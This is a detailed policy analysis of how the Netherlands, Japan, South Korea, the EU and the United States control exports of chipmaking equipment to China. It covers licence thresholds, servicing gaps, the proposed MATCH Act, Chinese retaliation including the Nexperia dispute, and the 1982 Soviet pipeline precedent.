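The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019, so EUV was the easy part of the talks. According to CSIS, the United States also wanted commitments that Dutch and Japanese companies would not replace the machines American companies could no longer sell to China, and would stop selling China their own advanced lithography machines. Washington had restricted its own companies first, partly to show that it wouldn't ask allies to bear a cost it was avoiding. In December 2022 it also blacklisted SMEE, China's leading lithography company, making it harder for SMEE to buy the parts it would need to compete with ASML and Nikon. CSIS thinks this probably helped to win over the two governments.

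Ministers in both countries could act under existing laws, although ASML had expected that the Dutch parliament would need to pass a new one. An agreement that required new legislation would have been much harder to reach.

The Dutch trade minister announced the plan on 8 March 2023, and Japan published a draft on 31 March. Japan's final rules followed in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese factories used the interval to buy more equipment. In June and July 2023 China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

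The Dutch *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, forbids anyone to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. The exporter applies through customs and names the recipient, the end user and the final destination. Officials can attach conditions to a licence or later withdraw it, including for reasons of foreign and security policy. Around the end of 2023, the government partly revoked a licence that let ASML ship two of its best immersion models to China.

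The government has changed the list three times since.

| In force | What the Dutch list covered |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | The more accurate immersion machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, and the thin films (pellicles) that protect EUV masks, with the machines that make them |
| 7 September 2024 | Added less accurate immersion machines |
| 1 April 2025 | Added inspection and measurement machines, more deposition and cleaning equipment, upgrades that speed up immersion machines, and software for designing masks |
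| 15 November 2025 | Moved the more accurate immersion machines and some other items to the EU's common list |

The deposition entries mattered to ASM, a Dutch company that specialises in deposition machines. Officials expected the first order to lead to 24 licence applications initially and 20 each year after that.

Coordination also covers how much notice governments give, because buyers can stockpile until a rule takes effect. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the controls and took effect the day after publication. The stated reason was to spare the industry considerable disadvantages, but the short notice also left Chinese buyers no time to place orders. The next extension, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), gave eleven weeks' notice so that companies could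 prepare.

Japan added 23 items in one step. Eleven concern deposition, four lithography, three etching, three cleaning, one heat treatment and one inspection. The Japanese list was broader than the Dutch one from the start, as one would expect given the two countries' industries. In 2024 Japan added a few more, including electron microscopes for analysing chips and technology for the newest type of transistor.

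### When a lithography machine needs a licence

The Wassenaar list already covered lithography machines with a light source wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which means EUV. It also covered machines with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nanometres or less. Officials calculate that size with the Rayleigh criterion, using a fixed value for K, the factor that reflects the rest of the process.

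The Wassenaar list set K at 0.35, a fairly ordinary value for a factory process. With that value, an immersion machine has a calculated resolution of 50 nanometres and needs no licence. The Dutch order kept the 45-nanometre limit but lowered K to 0.25, the physical minimum for a single exposure. The same machine now has a calculated resolution of 36 nanometres and falls under the control.

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Size with K = 0.35 (nm) | Size with K = 0.25 (nm) |
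|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older dry DUV (KrF) | 248 | 0.93 | 93 | 67 |
| Newer dry DUV (ArF) | 193 | 0.93 | 73 | 52 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 | 10 |

With K at 0.25, a 193-nanometre machine reaches the limit when its numerical aperture is about 1.07, a value it can't achieve without water between the lens and the wafer. The new constant therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones, but it doesn't account for multi-patterning.

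The Dutch rules deal with multi-patterning indirectly, through a second test called overlay, which measures how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. Multi-patterning needs good overlay, or the lines end up in the wrong places. The 2023 order required a licence for machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. This covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, as van Gerven reported in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*.

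The 2024 extension raised the limit to 2.40 nanometres, which made the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i subject to Dutch controls. The United States had already claimed control over shipments of those models to some Chinese factories. The extension therefore also moved licensing decisions for those shipments from the US government to the Dutch government.

A limit that applied only to the machine as sold would allow later upgrades. Since April 2025 exporters have also needed a licence for upgrades that raise a controlled machine's output by at least 1 per cent. Output matters more in a factory that relies on multi-patterning.

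### European law

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation applies directly in all 27 member states. Its Annex I is a common list of goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the EU. The European Commission updates the list, but national officials decide licence applications. They must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale and, if so, consult that state, but they can still approve the application.

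Three articles allow governments to go beyond the common list:

- Article 4 covers particular exports of unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo.
- Article 9 allows a member state to ban exports of unlisted goods, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights.
- Article 10 extends another member state's Article 9 list to a particular exporter, once officials have warned that exporter about a worrying use.

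The Dutch based their controls on Article 9, although soon after the 2023 understanding CSIS had expected them to use Article 4 because American officials had emphasized nuclear weapons and missiles so heavily. Article 9 suits the purpose better because it produces a standing list that exporters can read in advance, while Article 4 depends on a concern about a particular export.

The disadvantage of Article 9 is that each list is national, so a company making the same machine in another member state needed no licence unless that country had its own list or invoked Article 10. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden also adopted national lists, and these could differ in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

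The common list caught up in 2025. On 23 May, member states informed the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" (European Commission, 2025). This allowed the Commission to add items that Russia was blocking in Wassenaar. The new entries have numbers in the 500s to set them apart.

The Dutch government then had to take the duplicated items off its national list, which it did in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). An immersion machine with an overlay of 1.4 nanometres now needs a licence to leave any EU country, while one with an overlay of 2 nanometres needs a licence only under the Dutch order. The difference matters little in practice because ASML is the only European maker of either machine.

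Allies that adopt the same control list don't necessarily make the same licensing decisions. The EU could bar named Chinese chipmakers only through sanctions, which need unanimity, and the Dutch government says it judges each application on its merits. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the first order "country-neutral". Its *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that the licence requirement is not an export ban.

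Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament in May 2026 that these principles follow from the EU regulation (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*). They do describe how the Netherlands applies the regulation. But Article 9 expressly allows a ban, as the explanatory note to the 2023 order acknowledges, so the decision not to impose one is political.

### Japanese and South Korean law

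Article 48 of Japan's 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require permission for exports of particular goods to particular regions, in order to maintain international peace and security. Article 25 does the same for technology. The detailed lists are in cabinet and ministerial orders, so the government can add items without a vote in parliament.

In 1969 a Tokyo court found that the government had acted unlawfully when it refused licences for goods going to a trade exhibition in China. At the time, the act allowed restrictions only for economic reasons, and enforcing CoCom's embargo did not count as one. Parliament added the words on peace and security in 1987, after the Toshiba Machine scandal.

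Exporters need permission to ship the 23 items Japan added to its controls in 2023, whatever the destination. They can use simpler bulk licences for 42 friendly countries and territories, but need individual permission for the rest, including China. The rules don't single China out, although Article 48 would allow it. According to a Reuters report that CSIS cites, Japanese officials did not intend to start from a presumption of denial.

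Japan also keeps a list of suspect foreign buyers, but it has been narrower than the American one, covering organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Since October 2025, exporters of some sensitive unlisted goods have also had to seek permission when they know the goods are for conventional military use in countries such as China. This requirement is still much weaker than a ban on sales to a commercial chipmaker.

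A border control can also miss production that a company moves abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal, and Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule to stop it.

South Korea's main export control law, the Foreign Trade Act, requires licences for strategic items, mostly taken from multilateral lists, and allows officials to require them for other goods in certain situations. Since 2022 the government has used these powers to restrict exports of more than a thousand unlisted items to Russia and Belarus. It could presumably do something similar for etching or cleaning machines going to China, if it were willing to accept the retaliation.

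South Korea also has a law to protect industrial technology. According to an industry report quoted by CSIS, the government has used it "on numerous occasions" to stop companies from transferring technology to China, even without a direct military link. The law aims to protect South Korean competitiveness, but it may also give Seoul more control over know-how than some of its allies have.

### Whether the Wassenaar list is a limit

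Two CSIS papers disagree about whether allies can legally control chips and chipmaking equipment that no multilateral list covers. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston (2025) found that allies generally can. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter (2026) write that the Dutch and Japanese governments can't unilaterally control goods outside the Wassenaar list. They add that joining a small group of countries in controlling DUV machines would require a lot of slow legislative work.

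The laws and the 2023 rules support Allen and Goldston. The title of the Dutch order states that it covers equipment not named in Annex I, and the order cites the power in Article 9. Japan added its 23 items under an existing act. Neither government waited for Wassenaar, where Russia would have blocked the controls. The 2024 Dutch extension also counts against the second claim, since it took effect five days after the minister signed it on 2 September. Benson herself had co-written the 2023 paper that predicted the Dutch cabinet would act without a vote in parliament.

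Benson and Linafelter's argument about politics is better supported. Both governments prefer to act with others, and it took more than two years to turn the first Dutch list into an EU one. Their warning about legislation may also be right for measures that go beyond a control list, such as an American-style blacklist of commercial companies. Allen and Goldston similarly found that allies had the powers to match the American list of machines, but few equivalents of the other American tools.

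### One factory's order under three laws

Suppose a Chinese-owned factory makes 14-nanometre logic chips and has no known link to weapons. It orders a new immersion machine with an overlay of 1.4 nanometres, a general-purpose etching machine and spare parts. It also asks for an engineer to repair an immersion machine it bought in 2021. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that each country has a supplier for all of these, although no American company makes immersion machines.

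| Order | American rules | Dutch rules | Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New immersion machine | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case |
| General-purpose etching machine | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence | No licence |
| Part specially designed for the immersion machine | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case by case | Licence if the list covers the part |
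| Standard vacuum pump | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence | No licence |
| Engineer's labour, with no controlled parts, software or know-how | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence | No licence |

The three governments agree that the new immersion machine needs a licence, but an American official would refuse it by default. They differ more sharply on the ordinary etching machine. American rules cover it because of what the factory makes, whereas Dutch and Japanese officials look mainly at the machine itself. So Lam Research would lose the order, and Tokyo Electron could take it. A more specialised etching tool, of the kind on the Japanese and EU lists, would need a licence in all three countries.

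If the factory made 28-nanometre chips instead, an American company could sell it the etching machine and the pump and send the engineer, all without a licence. The Dutch and Japanese requirements would stay the same, and the immersion machine would still need a licence. Allied rules are therefore not looser in every respect, because they apply regardless of differences between factories that determine whether American rules require a licence.

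To deal with this, the Netherlands and Japan could add an end-use control for advanced chip factories, or all three governments could put more general-purpose machines under countrywide control. The MATCH Act takes the second approach for chokepoint equipment.

### The servicing gap

A service visit can involve parts, software, know-how and the engineer's labour, each of which export law treats differently. American rules cover all four when the factory makes advanced chips. A separate American rule bars US citizens, residents and companies from supporting such production without a licence, even if every part is foreign. Because of this rule, ASML told its American employees in October 2022 to stop serving customers in China. A year later Washington exempted individuals working for companies based in allied countries, so an American engineer at ASML can now do work that one at Lam Research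 can't.

Allied governments have no equivalent rule. Allen and Goldston report that they control services only where there is a link to weapons of mass destruction. The American rule rests on a similar link, but in 2022 American officials decided that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons. Other governments don't read their own laws that way. Part of the gap therefore comes from interpretation, so an ally that accepted the American reading might be able to narrow it without new legislation.

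The Dutch rules still cover a good deal of maintenance. The 2023 order applied to specially designed parts and software, and to technology necessary for a controlled machine's "use", which in EU export law includes installation, maintenance and repair. The rules apply regardless of the machine's age, so a specially designed part for an immersion machine bought in 2021 needs a licence today. The foreign ministry confirmed in correspondence published by Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, that the rules have covered exports for maintaining controlled machines since 2023. Officials decide these applications case by case too.

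Nieuwsuur then asked for a yes or no on whether any company needs a licence to service such a machine. The ministry referred the journalists back to its earlier answer. That answer was about exports, but an engineer who flies to Shanghai with ordinary tools and no controlled documents may not be exporting anything the rules cover.

The 2025 transfer to the EU list may have widened the gap slightly. The Dutch order covered know-how for using the most accurate machines. The general EU entry that replaced that provision has traditionally covered know-how for developing and producing equipment, but not for using it. The Dutch government said in its explanatory note that the transfer did not change the range of controlled products.

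Ordinary parts are a clearer omission from the controls. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that a machine needs all its parts to work, but that some are widely available and easy to replace, so controlling them would achieve little. That reasoning is sensible for a standard pump that other countries sell, but less convincing for a part that only ASML supplies. Nieuwsuur reported that in 2024 ASML sent an unlisted part for adjusting a chipmaking machine to a research institute owned by CETC, a Chinese defence electronics group. Experts consulted by the programme considered the part crucial. The ministry wouldn't discuss individual companies.

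Nieuwsuur also found that a quantum research academy in Shenzhen had received a DUV machine from ASML and inferred that the ministry must have granted a licence. But if the machine was a dry DUV model, ASML needed no licence under the Dutch thresholds.

The EU's arms embargo on China doesn't bring deliveries to a Chinese military institute under the military clause in Article 4 of the dual-use regulation. The embargo is a political declaration from 1989, and the regulation recognises only formal decisions, such as those of the EU Council or the UN Security Council. A Dutch exporter who suspects that an unlisted part will serve a military purpose in China therefore has no duty to report it, although the ministry says that companies often do. The duty applies only if the exporter knows of a link to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.

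Turning the declaration into a formal embargo would activate the military clause, but it would require a unanimous EU decision and be a major diplomatic step. The Dutch government could more easily add particular parts to its national list. It could also write a rule that covers servicing directly, and since April 2025 its chip equipment order has been based partly on a Dutch law on strategic services. When asked whether it was preparing such a rule, the ministry declined to comment on future measures.

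The MATCH Act, a US bill, would press allies to go further by requiring a licence, with a presumption of denial, for servicing advanced machines at certain Chinese factories, even machines delivered years ago. Sjoerdsma said in November 2026 that the bill's restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Members of parliament had asked whether a service ban might expose ASML to claims for breach of contract, but Sjoerdsma did not say in a written answer in June 2026 (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*).

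### The American reward for matching

The United States has also tried to encourage other countries to match its controls. On 6 September 2024, the day the Dutch government published its second list, it introduced new worldwide licence requirements for quantum computers, some 3D metal printers and a few kinds of chipmaking equipment, including certain etching machines. The same rule created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. A country that adopts an equivalent control on one of these items can qualify for the exception, which lets American companies ship that item there without a licence.

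If Japan controlled a particular etching machine and South Korea didn't, an American company could send the machine to a factory in Japan without a licence but would need one to send it to South Korea. The exception applies item by item, so a government benefits from each control it adopts, even if it doesn't match the whole American list.

The benefit is fairly small, however, because American officials already intended to approve most applications for close allies. The exception mainly saves paperwork and waiting time. It makes trade with the ally easier but does not compensate the ally's companies for sales they lose in China, so it gives ASML, which worries about Chinese orders, little reason to support a new control.

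The exemption from the American equipment rules of December 2024 was a more valuable reward because it let Japan and the Netherlands keep making their own licensing decisions on sales the rules would otherwise have covered. Allen and Goldston note that South Korea might qualify later by adopting equivalent controls.

Neither reward requires an ally to match American rules completely. The licence exception requires a government to control an item, but not to refuse the same buyers. Japan and the Netherlands received the December exemption even though they had no presumption of denial and no American-style control on service visits. If Washington wants allies to change those parts of their rules, it could make a future reward conditional on those changes. For example, it could offer faster American licences for parts that ASML and Tokyo Electron buy, in return for a common policy on servicing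 China's most advanced factories.

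## What happens when an ally will not match the controls

If rewards don't persuade an ally to match American controls, the US government can try to control exports of the ally's machines itself, using the de minimis and foreign direct product rules. Congress is close to passing a law that would require officials to do so, which the Dutch government says it can't accept. In the closest precedent, a 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, the United States backed down within five months.

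### How American law reaches foreign machines

Under the de minimis rule, an exporter adds up the value of the American parts and software in a foreign-made machine, counting only those that would need an American licence if shipped to the same destination on their own. If this controlled content exceeds a set share of the machine's value, the whole machine falls under American law.

Suppose a Dutch company builds a $10 million machine for a Chinese factory, with $1.2 million of controlled American content. The machine may contain other American parts, but they don't count. The controlled share is

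$$\frac{1.2}{10} = 12\%$$

| Threshold | Controlled content allowed | Does American law cover the machine? | American content to replace to avoid coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.5 million | No | None |
| 10% | $1 million | Yes | $200,000 |
| 0% | None | Yes | All $1.2 million |

The usual threshold is 25 per cent for China and 10 per cent for embargoed countries such as Iran, but American officials use zero for a few sensitive goods. In October 2023 they applied the zero threshold to some of ASML's older immersion machines when the buyer was an advanced Chinese factory. Washington thereby claimed control over models that Dutch rules didn't yet cover.

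The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made, regardless of its American content. Suppose the Dutch company replaces all $1.2 million of American content, but the machine's control board still has a $40 chip from a factory in Taiwan. That factory uses American etching and deposition machines, so American law treats its chips as products of American technology. If the finished machine is of a listed type and is going to China, the chip is enough to bring it under American control, even though it accounts for only 0.0004 per cent of the machine's value.

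Almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, so almost every modern machine contains a chip made with it. The MATCH Act's committee text would go further and presume that a machine's chips were made partly with American technology. A company that disagreed would have to prove where each chip came from.

A machine covered by American law may still get a licence, or not need one, but a company that ignores the rules takes a serious risk. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives covered by the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. The American government can also cut a foreign company off from American goods, which ASML would find very hard to survive because its immersion machines use light sources from California.

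### The December 2024 rule

On 2 December 2024 the American government extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. The new rule covers certain advanced machines going to any buyer in China, and a wider range of equipment going to a small group of blacklisted factories. The government also set the de minimis threshold at zero for any of this equipment that contains an American chip, so a company can't avoid the rule by using an American chip instead of a Taiwanese one.

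The rule exempts equipment shipped from 33 countries: Japan, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. The exemption depends on where the machine ships from, not on who owns the company. A Dutch company can therefore send a machine from the Netherlands under Dutch rules alone, but may need an American licence to send the same machine from a factory in Singapore.

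Washington had in effect claimed control over machines from all these countries but exempted most of its allies. It could bring many Dutch machines under American licensing just by removing the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would turn that choice into a duty with a deadline. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the act was in the defence policy bill released on 8 December 2026. That bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is a compromise between House and Senate negotiators. Earlier that day, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported a Democratic senator's view that the act was too broad and might slip to the next year.

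Neither chamber had voted on the compromise by 9 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day, with final votes in both chambers to follow (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The House had passed its earlier defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. That vote is poor evidence of support for chip controls, because most Democrats opposed the bill over the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

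Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiators had softened the act but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. The procedure below comes from the House committee's text of April 2026, and the negotiators may have changed any part of it.

| Days after enactment | What American officials must do |
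|---|---|
| 0 | Begin talks with every allied supplier country |
| 90 | Finish listing the chokepoint equipment and the Chinese factories to restrict |
| 120 | Report to Congress on the talks and on incentives that might help |
| 240 | Certify that every allied supplier country has matched the controls, or name those that haven't |
| 300 | Latest deadline if officials use the single 60-day waiver |

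The original bill allowed 150 days. Japan took about 177 days to bring its rules into force after the January 2023 understanding, and the Netherlands took about 217, so both would have missed that deadline but met the committee text's 240-day one. However, they had already agreed on what to do when those periods began, whereas the committee text's 240 days begin when the talks do. Allies might not see the list of equipment until day 90, which would leave them 150 days to write their rules.

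A longer deadline also gives Chinese factories more time to buy. At their 2024 pace of about 90 immersion machines a year from ASML, they could buy 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300. These estimates are probably high, since the Dutch government already requires export licenses for those machines and could refuse them. To limit this risk, the committee text allows the waiver only if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and American officials have acted to prevent stockpiling.

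To match the controls, an ally would need countrywide controls on chokepoint equipment and a presumption of denial for almost anything going to the named factories, or other measures with the "same practical effect". Those factories include advanced chip plants, Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, and restricted plants belonging to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Dutch policy of judging each application on its merits would probably not meet this standard unless officials refused nearly all applications.

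If any allied supplier country missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment shipped from that country. Equipment from complying allies would stay under those allies' own rules. The committee text would let officials extend the controls by claiming control over the finished machines, canceling existing exemptions, or restricting what foreign companies do with American parts. For example, they could let ASML buy Californian light sources only for machines that won't go to China. They would also write to the heads of the affected companies to explain the rules and the penalties.

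Servicing equipment at the named factories would need an American licence. Officials could also rely on an existing rule that forbids anyone from servicing or otherwise dealing in goods they know were exported illegally. If ASML shipped a machine in breach of the new rules, a contractor who later repaired it might also be breaking American law.

Under the committee text, once an ally has put all the controls in place, American officials "may" lift theirs, so an ally that complied would have no guarantee of getting its licensing powers back. If the ally later weakens its rules or its licensing decisions, officials must restore the American controls within 60 days of finding that it has done so. The act would expire after five years, though proceedings and obligations that had already begun would continue.

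### The case for compulsion

Supporters of compulsion argue that the United States has tried persuasion for long enough. After years of talks, Dutch and Japanese rules still fall short of American ones, and allied companies appear to have taken sales that American companies had to give up. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States has to rally its partners to keep China from getting equipment it needs for its military ambitions.

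The committee text would also protect American companies. It doesn't direct officials to adopt controls that allied companies can escape, and officials couldn't use the waiver in ways that harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. If compulsion worked, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron would face the same ban on the same Chinese customers.

Some evidence suggests that compulsion can work. The Dutch government added the older immersion machines to its own list within eleven months of Washington's claim to control them. It may have been planning the change anyway, but the episode suggests that a government that values control over its own exports may prefer to write a strict rule itself than be subject to a foreign one.

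An American rule could also give an ally political cover. If a Dutch exporter needs an American licence, a Dutch minister can blame Washington for a blocked sale instead of having to defend the decision in Beijing. The Dutch government, however, clearly doesn't want this cover.

### Allied objections

Dutch ministers object mainly on grounds of sovereignty. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," trade minister Sjoerdsma said before flying to Washington to lobby against the Match Act (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). In November he had told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell). His government also called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Earlier talks had not settled the matter, and Sjoerdsma seemed mainly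 irritated after meeting his American counterpart in June (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*).

Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are also at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JP Morgan expects a smaller effect and cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, Darroch reports. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, so the bank presumably expects some sales to China to continue or other customers to buy more. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, also objects that further restrictions might not stop China, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026).

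The EU supports the Dutch position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on each other, IO+ reported. The EU could also use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. The European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the laws it covers. If the Act were added, ASML would have to break either European or American law. The EU tried this in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more.

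Japan has similar commercial interests, and IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies the act could affect. The Japanese government also has particular reason to fear Chinese retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe consequences if it tightened limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and opened an anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese gas used in chipmaking.

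### Chinese retaliation and the Nexperia dispute

China has often responded to chip controls within days. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its first list, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In December 2024, the day after the American equipment rule, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. Chow reported in July 2026 that the Chinese government had also denounced plans to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill.

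China has also begun to copy American legal methods. In October 2025 it announced that foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. For the $10 million machine in the earlier example, $10,000 of rare earths would have been enough. The rules required case-by-case review for equipment used to make advanced chips. China suspended them in November under a truce with the United States, before these provisions took effect. If it brought them back, a machine built in the Netherlands for a factory in Taiwan could need a Chinese licence. Allies that accept the American rules will find it harder to argue that the Chinese ones are illegitimate.

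The dispute over Nexperia shows how retaliation can spread to other industries. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and appliances. The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have included Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block important decisions at Nexperia, citing a risk that bad management would move vital technology out of Europe. A Dutch court soon suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to leave for Nexperia to escape the blacklist. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

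On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70 per cent of its chips in China. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. The crisis eased after Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October. The United States suspended its ownership rule, China began to allow exports again, and the Dutch minister suspended his order in November. The ownership dispute continued in court.

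The Dutch government had acted under a law on vital supplies, not an export control, so the case doesn't show exactly how Beijing would respond to the MATCH Act. But ASML wasn't the target, and most of the damage fell on companies outside the dispute. Relief came largely from talks between Washington and Beijing, so an ally that adopts American controls under pressure could likewise suffer retaliation that it can't end by itself.

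Memory chips could be the next to run short. CXMT and YMTC, the Chinese memory makers covered by the committee text, had perhaps a twentieth of the world market for DRAM and a tenth for NAND in 2025. Memory was already scarce because AI data centres buy so much of it. If the two companies' factories lost foreign maintenance, their output would fall and their customers would turn to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which would raise prices elsewhere.

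Retaliation against the South Korean companies would do more damage. SK Hynix has about a third of the DRAM market and makes a third or more of its DRAM in Wuxi, China, so the Wuxi plant may supply more than a tenth of the world's DRAM. The committee text would exempt the plant from American controls, but Beijing could stop its exports as it stopped Nexperia's. Beijing would have to weigh the harm to Chinese electronics companies, which buy large amounts of South Korean memory.

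### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States has tried to control allied exports before. In the early 1980s European companies were supplying turbines and compressors for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's Soviet-backed government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from taking part. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

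Western European governments refused to go along. The European Community protested that the ban broke international law, and Britain ordered its companies not to comply. France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver compressors it had already built. The United States then barred Dresser-France from receiving American goods and technology, and the company lost access to a design database in Pittsburgh. By October the United States had penalised companies in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany.

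In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver instruments for detecting underground vibrations that it had agreed to supply to a French buyer. The instruments were meant for the Soviet Union, and Sensor had argued that the ban prevented delivery. The court found that the United States had no right under international law to control a Dutch company's exports in this way.

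Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982. He said the allies had agreed to study stricter controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being part of any agreement. Gas reached Western Europe through the pipeline in 1984, with little delay. The Europeans also resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union while asking them to give up industrial exports. Dutch ministers could now make a similar complaint about American sales of AI chips to China.

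The 1982 dispute is a good guide to how allied governments react, but a weaker one to what their companies would do. European turbine makers already had many of the American parts and designs they needed, and a French company could make the crucial rotors itself. ASML, by contrast, needs a steady supply of American light sources. Companies have also grown used to obeying American export rules, as TSMC did when it stopped supplying Huawei. ASML would probably comply with an American order while the Dutch government protested.

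The governments also disagree less than they did in 1982, when Western Europe wanted the gas and the pipeline had no direct military use. The Netherlands already restricts most of the machines at issue, so the dispute is about how far the restrictions should go and who decides. The MATCH Act would also give months of warning and a way to comply, whereas the pipeline ban took effect within days.

Forcing an ally to comply would be harder now for two other reasons. China can stop exports that European and Japanese factories depend on, whereas the Soviet Union had little economic power over Western Europe. And the United States could punish Dresser-France without much harm to itself, but it couldn't cut off ASML for long without hurting Intel and Micron, which need ASML's machines. It is therefore doubtful that Washington would carry out its most severe threats against ASML. Compulsion would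 also give manufacturers a lasting reason to remove American technology from their products.

### Alternatives to compulsion

Compensation would address the losses most directly. ASML keeps a little over half its revenue after the direct costs of production. If it lost $9 billion of sales, replacing the lost margin would cost more than $4.5 billion a year, over eighteen times the $250 million that the State Department announced for Pax Silica. Paying that to one of Europe's most valuable companies would be hard to defend politically, and EU rules limit state aid. Governments could instead subsidise new factories at home that would buy the machines. This would help ASML only if it had machines to spare, but taxpayers would get factories for their money.

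Offering allies better access to the American market would cost less public money. In August 2025 the United States promised to cap tariffs on most European goods, including chips, at 15 per cent, and the EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. Washington could offer zero tariffs on chipmaking equipment to countries with matching controls. The value of such an offer depends on whether companies expect it to last, and frequent changes in American tariffs give them reason to doubt that it will.

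A joint defence against retaliation would address what the Dutch and Japanese governments have most reason to fear. A 2023 EU law lets the bloc answer economic coercion with tariffs and limits on public contracts, and the G7 created a platform for discussing coercion the same year, but neither commits anyone to help a particular victim. A stronger agreement could require members to share scarce supplies with a targeted ally.

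Stockpiles could make that promise more believable. Nexperia's sales are about $2 billion a year, so a reserve equal to three months of its output would cost around $500 million. Companies would have to keep thousands of different parts and replace old stock, but a few weeks of lost car production could easily cost more. Reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths takes longer. Japan set out to do so after a cut-off in 2010, and still relied on China for about 60 per cent of its supply more than a decade later.

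American negotiators could also ask for less. The Netherlands might accept a firm ban on more immersion machines if it kept control over its own licences and could approve safety repairs. That would leave some Chinese factories running longer than Washington wants, but the agreement would be less likely to break down.

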